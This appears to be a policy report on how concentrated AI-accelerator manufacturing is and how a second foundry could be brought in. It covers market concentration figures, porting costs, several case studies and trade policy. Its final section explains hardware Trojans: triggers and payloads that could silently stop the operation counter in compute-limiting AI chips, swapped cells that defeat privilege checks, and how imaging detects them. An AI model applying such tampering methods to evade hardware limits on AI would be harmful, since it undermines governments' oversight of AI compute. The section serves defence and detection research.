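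Rapidus is a Japanese company that the government and large manufacturers set up in 2022, and it uses technology from IBM. It made prototype 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. A working prototype is weak evidence of good yield across thousands of wafers, and Rapidus has no other products to support it while it learns.

Export controls prevent SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, from buying EUV machines. It instead prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. It has made 7 nm chips for Huawei's accelerators this way. In December 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that a newer Huawei phone processor used an improved process that still fell short of its rivals' 5 nm processes. Reuters reported the same month that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine,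 which had not yet produced working chips.

SMIC gives China a source of accelerators that the US government cannot simply cut off. It does little to reduce the rest of the world's dependence on TSMC, because it does not make comparable chips and has little spare capacity.

### Calculating concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every producer's market share, in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal producers score 1,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

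TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the figures for all foundry work in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had 72.5 per cent, Samsung 5.9, SMIC 5.4, UMC 3.9 and GlobalFoundries 3.2:

HHI ≈ 72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² = 5,256 + 35 + 29 + 15 + 10 = 5,345

The smaller foundries add only about 10 points. Concentration is also rising. By Counterpoint Research's figures, the five largest foundries contributed about 4,420 points in the second quarter of 2024 and about 5,720 in the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC's share was 75 per cent.

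The result depends on how narrowly one defines the market. TrendForce's figures include display drivers and power chips, which many foundries can make and which cannot substitute for an accelerator. The narrower markets in the table are more relevant to AI chips.

| Step | Shares used | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All foundry work, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, nine others, small remainder | about 5,350 |
| Leading-edge logic, 2025–26 | TSMC about 90%, Samsung and Intel the rest | 8,100–8,200 |
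| CoWoS and similar packaging, forecast for 2026 | TSMC about 72% | at least 5,180 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | 50%, 33%, 18% | about 3,910 |
| Design software, 2024 | 31%, 30%, 13%, others unknown | at least 2,030 |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |

The packaging figure is the weakest. It is derived from the DIGITIMES forecast that "CoWoS-like" methods would make up 28 per cent of capacity, on the assumption that TSMC has all the rest.

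If TSMC, Samsung and Intel each had a third of leading-edge production, the index for logic would fall from over 8,100 to 3,333. But all three would depend on ASML for EUV machines as much as they do now, and ASML would still buy its mirrors from Zeiss. The index measures only how production is divided among companies at one step, so it doesn't reflect the suppliers they share at the step before.

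Shared location causes a similar error, because a war in Korea would hit SK Hynix and Samsung together. Grouping the memory shares by the producer's home country puts 83 per cent in South Korea and 18 per cent in the United States, which raises the sum of squared shares from 3,910 to 7,213 (83² + 18²).

A buyer could measure dependence on each supplier in the chain by asking what share of accelerators nobody could make without that supplier, and how soon losing it would reduce production. If TSMC's plants stopped, nearly all accelerator production would stop. If ASML stopped deliveries, the foundries could keep using the machines they have but could not expand, and production would decline as machines broke down and spare parts ran out.

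### Which risks diversity reduces

Each kind of diversity protects against some risks and does nothing about others.

| Risk | Several vendors | Several foundries | Several sites of one foundry | Several countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or blockade around Taiwan | No help while all use TSMC | Helps if the others are outside Taiwan and can package chips | Helps only if a site abroad can finish chips | Helps on the same condition |
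| Earthquake or other disaster | No help while all use TSMC | Helps if the plants are far apart | Helps if the plants are far apart | Helps |
| Export ban | Helps only if a vendor is outside the ban | Helps only if a foundry is outside the ban | Little help, as one company obeys the ban everywhere | Helps only if the governments act independently |
| Price power | Limits the vendor's prices, not the foundry's | Helps if a rival has spare capacity | No help | No help by itself |
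| Sabotage | Limits damage from one vendor's design | Limits damage from one manufacturer | Little help if the sites share files and staff | Little help if one company runs all the plants |

**War or blockade.** *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) estimated that electronics makers worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue if all Taiwanese foundries stopped for a year. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The first figure assumes a complete stop and counts only the makers' lost sales, not damage to the wider economy. It also predates the AI boom. TSMC earned $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026), slightly more than in all of 2020, so the same stoppage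 would probably cost far more today.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, and a blockade about half that. Its war scenario includes American involvement, collapsing trade and a financial shock as well as the loss of chips, so more foundries elsewhere would avoid only part of the cost.

Neither estimate covers AI computing, but Epoch AI's production times allow a rough one. A foundry makes an accelerator's logic about 16 weeks before the vendor ships the chip, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment. If all chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan stopped, vendors could keep shipping already packaged chips for about eight weeks at most, not counting any stocks. Chips made in Arizona could not be finished until another company could package them. AI services would continue on the accelerators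 already in data centres, but the supply of new computing power would nearly stop.

The non-Taiwanese foundries could not fill the gap quickly. The tenth of advanced production outside TSMC is slightly less than the 12 per cent that the four big accelerator vendors used in 2025, and AI's share has probably grown since. Samsung and Intel also have other customers, and moving a chip design to them requires a long redesign. Even after a redesign, the lack of packaging would delay production.

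**Natural disaster.** Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and so far TSMC has recovered from them quickly. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, it had over 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. A smaller earthquake in January 2025, centred in Chiayi County, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. TSMC is now adding three packaging plants in Chiayi, according to The Next Web. These will ease the shortage of packaging capacity, the scarcest step in production, but put more of that capacity in an earthquake zone. Overseas plants would help more, provided they can make the same chips. TSMC's operating plants in Nanjing, China, and Kumamoto, Japan, make older generations that accelerators do not use.

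In May 2025 the US government told the chip-design software companies to stop certain sales to China, and lifted the restriction about five weeks later. A Chinese chip designer with licences from all three leading suppliers would have lost access to all of them at once, since each has to follow US export rules. Those rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by switching from a Taiwanese foundry to a Korean one. Exposure to export bans therefore depends on how many governments can each stop supply by themselves.

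Other countries have similar power over the West. According to Business Today, the American-led Pax Silica initiative aims to reduce dependence on supply chains where China controls a critical step, particularly rare earths. A second leading foundry would not remove that dependence if both foundries' equipment needed magnets made from Chinese rare earths.

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. This margin is partly due to better technology and partly due to the lack of an alternative. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3, 4 and 5 nm lines were fully booked, so customers could hardly threaten to leave.

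More producers do not guarantee lower prices, however. The DRAM market has three large suppliers and a growing Chinese one, and scores about 2,800 on the index, roughly half the foundry market's score. Counterpoint Research found that DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, largely because prices had soared. All the suppliers were short of capacity, so none had to cut prices to win orders. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports that long-term contracts with price ceilings now cover almost half of purchases, which helps to slow further increases. During a shortage, such a contract may protect a buyer more than another supplier with no spare capacity would.

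## How a second manufacturer can be brought in

A second source is a manufacturer that can supply the same part or an interchangeable one. To set one up for an advanced chip, engineers have to repeat much of the design work, because a finished layout fits only one process. Lu Dai of the chip designer Qualcomm said in SEMI's *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide* that the company would like its designs to be fully portable to any foundry, but that this is difficult because each new process adds constraints.

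### Which files carry over

Engineers write a chip's logic as code that specifies how data moves between small stores, called registers, at each tick of the clock. The code does not mention transistors, so most of it can be reused at any foundry, along with the tests that check it. Design software then turns the code into a netlist, a list of simple circuits and the connections between them. According to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of chip designs, this step needs a technology library for the process that will make the chip. The library contains standard cells, which are ready-drawn circuits for basic operations. Each foundry's cells have their own sizes and delays, so the netlist and every later stage of the design have to change when a second foundry is brought in.

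The foundry supplies the library in a process design kit, along with its design rules and transistor models. Jonathan Knudsen, an Intel engineer quoted in Design & Reuse, warns that anything missing from the kit leads to faulty chips and redesign.

| Part of the design | At a new foundry |
|---|---|
| Code, logic tests and most software | Carry over with small changes |
| Netlist | Software generates it again from the new cell library |
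| Physical layout | Engineers place and connect the cells again, then recheck timing, heat and power |
| On-chip memory | Engineers replace it with blocks that fit the new process |
| Analogue circuits | Engineers resize them, and sometimes choose a different circuit |
| Licensed blocks | The supplier needs a version that works on the new process |
| Masks | The new foundry needs a complete new set |

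Even processes with similar names differ. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites TechInsights estimates of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2 nm process, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2 nm process. By these figures, the same logic would take about 35 per cent more area at Samsung than at TSMC, although the figures depend on which cells a design uses. Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC* notes that the whole industry once followed a single roadmap, but the three leading foundries increasingly diverge. Intel's 18A, for instance, feeds power through the back of the wafer, which changes how engineers lay out the wiring on the front.

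Software automates most, but not all, of the work of porting digital logic. *HighTide* (2026), a collection of open chip designs, used AI agents to move designs between freely available processes. For each new process, the agents had to generate new memory blocks and work out new clock speeds. The layout software crashed on one design until the agents skipped a step.

### Analogue circuits

Analogue circuits work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. An accelerator needs them to generate its clock, exchange data with its memory and measure its temperature. Constrained AI hardware would also need them for sensors that detect tampering. *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng et al., 2026) describes analogue layout as one of the least automated steps in chip design, because it depends on an engineer's judgement about matching and symmetry. Moving these circuits to another foundry is hard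 even if the node stays the same. According to Electronic Specifier, each foundry's transistors have their own electrical properties, such as the voltage at which they switch on, so engineers traditionally rebuild the circuits component by component.

*AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) found that direct copies of circuits usually failed when moved to a new process. Its 54 tasks involved moving ten circuits from an old 0.18 µm process to a 130 nm one. Replacing each transistor with its nearest equivalent, and changing nothing else, met the requirements in only two tasks. Many tasks also lowered the supply voltage from 1.8 to 1.2 volts, as newer processes often do. A stack of five transistors that works at 1.8 volts may not have enough voltage for each transistor at 1.2, in which case the designer needs a different circuit.

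AI models did better, but mainly on simple circuits. At the original voltage, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts on the easiest group and no more than 22 per cent on any harder group. When it could see simulation results and try again, it solved about half of all the feasible tasks. The models had no tools of their own and used at most medium reasoning effort, so a company could probably get better results from them.

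*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) is more optimistic. It lists porting among the tasks engineers can already delegate to AI agents, because the existing design narrows the search. Checking the finished layout remains difficult. *ReLay* converts existing layouts into programs that can redraw them for another process after a one-line change. This research uses old, open processes, and nobody has published comparable results for 2 nm.

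Porting can also improve the original design. *Analog-DB* (2026), a library of analogue circuits, describes moving voltage regulators among three processes and reports that "no port was mechanical". One port exposed a defect that the first foundry's models had hidden.

### Masks, test chips and yield

Tape-out is when the design team hands the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry then makes masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern, and uses them to produce sample chips. The customer tests these before approving mass production and often finds mistakes. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) reports that every revision requires some new masks and takes a few months. Intel first switched on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020 and was still revising it two years later.

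The foundry must also reach an acceptable yield. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, a simple estimate of the share of working chips is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. Nam mentions a market assumption that Samsung's 2 nm yield has passed 60 per cent, but gives no chip size. If the figure were for a 100-square-millimetre chip, it would imply about 0.51 defects per square centimetre, and a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, would have a yield of under 2 per cent. Vendors get many more usable chips than this because they include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But a good yield on phone chips is still weak evidence that a foundry can make large accelerators economically.

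### How long it takes and what it costs

Licensed blocks, such as memory controllers and network interfaces, can take the longest to move. In *Intel foundry a last chance*, the blogger damnang2 estimates that moving one from TSMC to Intel's 18A takes 12 to 18 months or more, because the supplier has to redo the layout and prove the block in silicon. This is only one writer's estimate, but there seems to be no better public figure. Suppose a vendor began a port in January 2027 and needed 15 months to reach tape-out, four months for the first samples, four for one revision and four to produce the first chips for sale. Those chips would arrive in spring 2029. An accelerator is useful at the frontier for only three or four years, so a vendor that wants a second source needs to plan for it while designing the chip.

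The full cost of a port is harder to establish, because vendors do not publish it. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a 2 nm chip costs about $725 million, but that includes software and logic checks that a port would not repeat. A set of leading-edge masks alone costs tens of millions of dollars. The engineers' time may matter more than either. *The EDA Primer from RTL to Silicon* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) says that a delay of even three months can cost a vendor billions, and that the supply of chip engineers is shrinking. If a port delayed the vendor's next accelerator by that long, the delay could cost more than the port.

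### Apple's A9

In 2015, Apple used two foundries to make the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s. Samsung made one version on its 14 nm process and TSMC made the other on its 16 nm process. The analysis firm Chipworks measured Samsung's chip at 96 square millimetres and TSMC's at 104.5, so about 8 per cent fewer of TSMC's would fit on a wafer. Both ran the same software, and customers could not choose which one they got.

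Some owners ran a test that kept the processor busy until the battery was empty. Phones with TSMC's chip lasted nearly eight hours and those with Samsung's about six. Apple replied that the test was unrealistic and that battery life in normal use varied by only 2 to 3 per cent. Consumer Reports, which tested calls and web browsing, also found practically no difference.

The owners' test is the better guide for AI accelerators, because a data centre keeps its chips busy nearly all the time and even a small difference in efficiency would affect its electricity bill. Chips in a training run work in step, so the faster version would often have to wait for the slower one. An operator with both versions would probably put them in separate clusters.

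Apple returned to a single foundry the next year, giving all A10 production to TSMC. The A9 shows that a vendor with large orders can sell two versions of a leading-edge chip as the same product, but Apple did not consider the arrangement valuable enough to keep.

### Tesla's AI5

The two versions of Tesla's AI5 chip differ more than Apple's did. According to TrendForce's *Musk Signals Tesla AI5 Mass Production Delay to 2027*, TSMC will use a 3 nm process and Samsung a 2 nm one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the versions would differ slightly because the two companies "translate designs to physical form differently", but that the AI software would run identically on both. A standard that limited training would also need assurance that both versions count operations identically. A laboratory could run the same program on both and reject the pair if their operation counters disagreed.

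Musk announced the tape-out in April 2026. In July, a Samsung engineer disclosed that Samsung's 2 nm version had taped out, "several months" after TSMC's according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026). The order is not entirely clear, because a prototype that Musk showed was marked as made in South Korea in the 13th week of 2026, though the mark may refer only to packaging.

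In late November 2026, Tesla's AI5 chip was in pilot production and the company was aiming for volume production in 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). Musk had just said that the chip would go into Tesla's Optimus robots while its cars stayed on the older AI4. Limited supply may be part of the reason. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Taiwanese report that Global Unichip, the TSMC affiliate handling the TSMC version, will prioritize Google and Microsoft for its limited 3 nm capacity. Large-scale use in cars may therefore wait until 2028.

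Motori Magazine's *Tesla AI5 a Optimus, auto ferme ad AI4* reports estimates of a few thousand chips for robots around April 2027, and gives the second half of that year as the expected start of Samsung's production in Texas. None of the companies has confirmed these dates. On that schedule, Samsung could relieve a shortage at TSMC only if its new plant achieved good yields on a process newer than TSMC's.

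Tesla does not plan to repeat the arrangement. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Completes Tesla AI5 Tape-out* (2026) reports that Samsung alone will make the next chip, AI6, and TSMC will make AI6.5. Tesla will still use two foundries, but only one for each chip. This avoids the cost of porting each design to a second foundry and lets Tesla bargain with both. If one foundry stopped, though, Tesla would have to adapt its products to the other foundry's chip.

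### AMD as a second source for Intel

IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for the personal computer it launched in 1981, and pressed for a second supplier. This led Intel and AMD to sign a ten-year agreement in 1982 that let each make products the other had developed. AMD became a very successful second source. It made Intel's 8086, 8088 and 80286, and its fastest 80286 chips ran faster than Intel's. Licensing was easier then because chips were far simpler, so a licensee could adapt a layout to its own plant with much less work than it would take today.

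Intel launched its next processor, the 386, in 1985 and kept it to itself. AMD took Intel to arbitration in 1987 and eventually won damages and rights to the patents involved. California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994. By then AMD had developed its own 386, which it began selling in 1991, more than five years after Intel's.

By 1985 the IBM PC had made Intel's processors the industry standard, so Intel no longer needed a partner to reassure buyers. A buyer or government that relies on a second-source licence should therefore make sure the licence covers later generations of the chip, and could require the vendor to deposit the design files with a third party. Otherwise the vendor can end the arrangement just when its product becomes indispensable.

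AMD survived as a competitor because its processors used the same instruction set as Intel's and so ran the same programs. Buyers could switch between the two companies even after each had its own designs. A common instruction set for AI accelerators, which the IEEE's P3935 project covers, could give buyers a similar choice of vendors.

### VHDL and the Pentagon's spare parts

VHDL, a language for writing chip code, grew out of the US Department of Defense's difficulty in replacing specialised chips. The department bought systems containing chips from many suppliers, and kept the systems long after some of those suppliers had stopped making the parts. Without a clear description of what a chip did, a new manufacturer had to work it out by studying the old chip. In 1983 the department hired Intermetrics, IBM and Texas Instruments to develop a common language under its programme for very high-speed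 integrated circuits. The IEEE published the language as IEEE 1076 in 1987, and from 1988 the department required suppliers to document new specialised chips in it.

Lost design knowledge is still a problem. IN2FAB, a company that moves old designs to new foundries, says on SemiWiki that the original design team has often left and the owner may have only a few files. IN2FAB usually needs at least the layout and the netlist.

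VHDL and its main rival, Verilog, are both IEEE standards that make a chip's logic portable between design tools and foundries, but they do not cover cells, layouts or masks. If the code were stored in a standard language, a second manufacturer would not have to reverse engineer the chip, but it would still need about two years, as in the example above.

### Interfaces for memory and chiplets

JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, specifies how a stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data with a processor. Its HBM4 standard, published in 2025, sets details such as the 2,048 data connections per stack, the voltages and the timing of commands, but lets manufacturers choose their own memory cells and stacking methods. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can therefore sell competing stacks for the same accelerator without sharing their production techniques.

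Meeting the specification doesn't guarantee orders, because a stack can follow the standard and still run too hot or fail too often. Samsung's HBM3E, an earlier generation, reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in 2025, about a year and a half after SK Hynix began volume production of its own. Stacks may also become less interchangeable. The Korea Herald's *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes* reports that Samsung is developing the base die for HBM5 on a 2 nm process, after using 4 nm for HBM4. More advanced base dies have room for custom functions ordered by one customer, and another supplier's stack would then not be a direct replacement.

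A vendor can also limit how much of a chip it has to port by dividing it into chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together in one package. AMD did this in 2019, when TSMC made the computing parts of its processors and GlobalFoundries made the input and output part on an older process. AMD connected them with its own link, but Intel, AMD, TSMC, Samsung and other companies launched a common specification for such links, UCIe, in 2022. With it, a vendor could port the computing chiplet to a new foundry and keep the others. A security chiplet could stay on an older process that many foundries offer.

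UCIe standardises how the link between chiplets behaves, but not the transistors that drive it. *CLIPGen* (2026), a tool that generates UCIe links, has separate configurations for two TSMC processes and one GlobalFoundries process. The same mathematical models work for all three, but each configuration needs its own transistor names, sizes and electrical data. The chiplets must also meet the packaging company's rules for connection spacing and heat removal.

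Standards can make the code, the memory connection and the links between chiplets portable, but the cell libraries, layouts, on-chip memory, analogue circuits, masks and yields remain specific to each foundry. Foundries compete on these, so they have little reason to standardise them.

### When a second source is worth the cost

A vendor can compare the yearly cost of a second source with the losses it would avoid in an outage:

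break-even probability = yearly cost of the second source ÷ loss avoided in an outage

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Both vendors sell one accelerator design for two years and spend $500 million on porting it. Foundry work costs them a tenth of sales. The second foundry makes a fifth of the chips and charges 25 per cent more. During a year-long outage at the main foundry, the second raises its output enough to save 30 per cent of the profit the vendor would otherwise lose.

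| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Porting cost per year | $250 million | $250 million |
| Extra manufacturing cost per year | $500 million | $25 million |
| Total yearly cost | $750 million | $275 million |
| Profit lost in an outage without a second source | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| Loss avoided | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Break-even probability per year | 4.2% | 31% |

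The small vendor should not pay for a second source, because its porting costs are the same as the large vendor's and it has much less to protect. The large vendor should pay for one if it expects such an outage more often than about once in 24 years. If the yearly probability were 2 per cent, it would spend $750 million a year to avoid an average of $360 million in losses, so it would stay with one foundry.

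But the vendor's profit is only part of the loss. Suppose the extra chips also saved customers and the wider economy $72 billion during the outage. The total saving would then be $90 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.8 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the public would gain an average of $1.44 billion a year from an arrangement that costs the vendor a net $390 million. A government could pay the vendor slightly more than $390 million a year, and the public would still gain about $1 billion a year on average.

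The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent. If both foundries relied on the same packaging plant and that plant stopped, the second source would save nothing. A port that the vendor paid for but never used would also save little, because the vendor would have to compete for capacity with everyone else who had lost their supplier.

### Splitting production raises costs

The usual objection to second sources is that foundries improve by making chips, so each one improves more slowly if a vendor splits its orders. In a 1994 study of memory chips, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that unit costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm doubled its total output. A firm also learned from other firms' output, but only about a third as much as from its own.

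At that rate, two foundries that each made half of the chips would be one doubling behind a single producer, and their costs would be 25 per cent higher. If each learned a third as much from the other's output as from its own, their costs would be about 14 per cent higher. With an 80/20 split, the average cost would rise by about 9 per cent with this shared learning and 20 per cent without it. If the large vendor in the example paid the full 20 per cent, its second source would cost about $2.2 billion a year and the break-even probability would rise to about 12 per cent.

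Splitting orders between manufacturers slows learning less for a foundry than for a memory maker, because a foundry learns from all its customers' chips on a process. TSMC's advanced lines are full, so if Nvidia moved a fifth of its orders to Samsung, other customers would take the freed capacity and TSMC would learn almost as fast as before. Samsung would gain practice it lacks. Some learning is specific to one design, such as finding which part of a layout often fails, and each foundry would have to do that separately.

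If every buyer waits for Samsung or Intel to match TSMC's yields before ordering, neither company may ever get enough practice to match them. A buyer that orders early pays for the poor yields, while later customers benefit from the improvements. Buyers therefore tend to order less from a second foundry than would be best for them as a group, which is the strongest argument for coordinated purchases or public support.

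### Purchase commitments

A long-term order gives a foundry a reason to install machines and lets it learn from making chips in volume. In July 2025, Samsung won a contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip. The contract is worth $16.5 billion and runs until 2033, which averages about $2 billion a year. The Korea Herald reported in April 2026 that Samsung's foundry business was losing around 1 trillion won a quarter, or about $2.7 billion a year. Even if the contract were very profitable, it could cover only part of that loss, so Samsung needs several such customers.

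The buyer takes a risk too, because it has committed to a foundry that may deliver late. It could pay for production capacity in advance under a contract that lets it leave if yields miss agreed targets. Governments buy too few accelerators to fill a plant, but they could help by ordering chips for their own data centres from a second manufacturer, or by guaranteeing to buy a minimum quantity if private demand falls short.

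Musk has also proposed that his companies build their own plant, Terafab. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Terafab aims for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule Musk called uncertain. TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity, but it insists on operating any plant it uses, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. Buyers would gain a new foundry company only if Terafab, which has no record of making chips, ran the plant itself.

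### Subsidies and public stakes

Building a leading plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and running one costs more outside Taiwan. Observer reports that TSMC expects higher costs at its overseas factories as more production lines open there. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to manufacturers, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. TSMC's grants made another site possible but did not increase foundry diversity, which would have required giving the money to its rivals.

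The act also supported Intel and Samsung. But a grant for a building doesn't bring customers, and a half-empty plant improves its manufacturing slowly. Some of the money might achieve more if it paid for ports. At a hypothetical cost of $500 million each, the $6.6 billion would pay for 13 ports, though the second foundry would also need capacity to make the chips. Governments could make payments conditional on finished, tested chips, so that a vendor could not collect the money for a design it never manufactured.

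Some governments have bought shares instead. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised. Japan has invested in Rapidus, committing about ¥1.7 trillion of public money by 2025. A stake can keep a weak foundry in business long enough to find customers, and taxpayers share in any success. But it also gives the government an interest in one company's sales, so chip buyers might suspect that export licences or safety certificates favoured that company. A rival government could use the stake as a reason to distrust the foundry's chips.

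### Tariffs

Tariffs make imported chips more expensive, so they encourage manufacturers to build plants in the importing country. They lead customers to switch foundries only if another foundry can supply the chips. Customers competing for TSMC's wafers would mostly pay the tariff. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, but exempted chips for American data centres, which have the most orders to move. Under a trade deal with Taiwan announced that month, companies that build plants in the United States could import chips duty-free in proportion to the capacity they add. TSMC can qualify by expanding in Arizona, so its customers would have little reason to switch foundries.

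A tariff would favour a second manufacturer more directly if it applied to chips from any foundry above a set market share. But it would raise the cost of AI computing for years before a rival was ready, and nobody has shown that it would produce a rival faster than guaranteed orders would.

### The Pax Silica accord

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration is part of the American-led Pax Silica initiative. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes diversified supply chains as the best way to achieve resilience and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation. It does not commit any member to buy chips, fund a plant or pay for a port.

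Members of the US-led pact on AI supply chains could still use it to find where a second manufacturer is needed. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that they will share information about where supply needs more diversity, and Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* describes plans for a joint list of critical technologies. Companies rarely disclose which of their suppliers depend on the same plant, so a shared list could reveal, for example, that two foundries rely on one packaging site. Earlier US State Department plans for the initiative went further and included joint ventures and co-investment, according to The Indian Express' *'Strategic and essential'*.

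Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, were not among the first signatories, although Mint reported that the Netherlands was expected to sign the following week. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes criticism that the wider initiative is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, but considers it better placed than the alternatives. China is not a member. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

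The accord could help second manufacturers most if its members shared the cost of bringing one in. South Korea and Japan have foundries that need customers, the United States has the vendors, and several other members want reliable access to accelerators. Together they could promise to buy a fixed number of accelerators from whichever vendor first qualified a second foundry with its own packaging outside Taiwan. The promise would spread the early cost of poor yields over several buyers, and the members would pay nothing if no vendor succeeded.

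## Independent manufacture as protection against sabotage

A second manufacturer can protect against sabotage as well as shortages, because tampering in one factory does not alter the chips from another. This matters more for constrained AI hardware than for most products, because governments that expect one another to cheat would all rely on it. The protection depends on what the two factories share, and a second factory does not help if both build from the same sabotaged design.

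### How a hardware Trojan works

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides it into a trigger, which sets it off, and a payload, which does the damage. In a guarantee processor, the trigger might be a particular 128-bit number inside a licence message, and the payload might stop the operation counter. A laboratory that tried a billion random numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to find that number.

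A foundry can add, remove or replace circuits in a chip's layout. The A2 attack, which researchers demonstrated in 2016, adds a tiny analogue circuit as its trigger. A program with no special privileges can activate the trigger and then take control of the processor.

Designers can make it harder to add a malicious circuit (a Trojan) by filling a chip's empty space with circuits whose removal would be noticeable. They cannot fill all of it, because the wiring would become too crowded. Trippel and colleagues measured more than 60 layouts of three real designs that used existing protections. Some protections made no difference, and others still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

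Companies other than the foundry could also sabotage a chip. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper, rates the threat at 10 out of 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that combines the design's parts all collude. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers only rank the threats, but the reasoning behind the ranking is convincing. A designer knows which inputs are rare enough to make a good trigger for a Trojan, and can put the Trojan into the approved layout. A manufacturer has to depart from that layout, which an inspector can in principle discover.

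A second foundry helps only against Trojans inserted during manufacture, which are less dangerous than Trojans in the chip's code. Most of that code carries over from one foundry to another, and a Trojan in it would carry over too.

### What testing and imaging can find

*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) groups methods for detecting Trojans into three kinds. Factory tests compare a chip's behaviour or power use with what engineers expect, but a dormant Trojan may not noticeably change either. Monitoring circuits can check a chip in use, but they take up space and could contain a Trojan themselves. The most direct method is to take a chip apart and compare it with its design, which destroys the chip and can take months.

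Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a German and Belgian team tried a faster version of the last method on four chips in 2023. They photographed the lowest layers of each chip with a scanning electron microscope, and software compared every standard cell with the design files. The team could not alter finished chips, so one member changed the design files, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells.

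*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. The table covers the six changes on each chip in which one cell replaced another.

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
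| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, although bright specks in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. But the 2023 team had not chosen replacement cells for their resemblance to the originals, as a skilled attacker would. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched each cell library for pairs of cells that have different functions but look alike. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical patterns of connections, the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had only near-identical pairs.

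Most of these pairs are logical opposites. For example, an inverter flips a signal that a buffer passes on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in the 28 nm layout of an open-source processor and three in a 65 nm version, but did not manufacture the chips. After the swap, the processor's check on whether a program may use protected functions always passed, so any program could read the secret keys. Testing whether an ordinary program can do something forbidden would reveal this Trojan, and a version with a rare trigger would need many more swapped cells.

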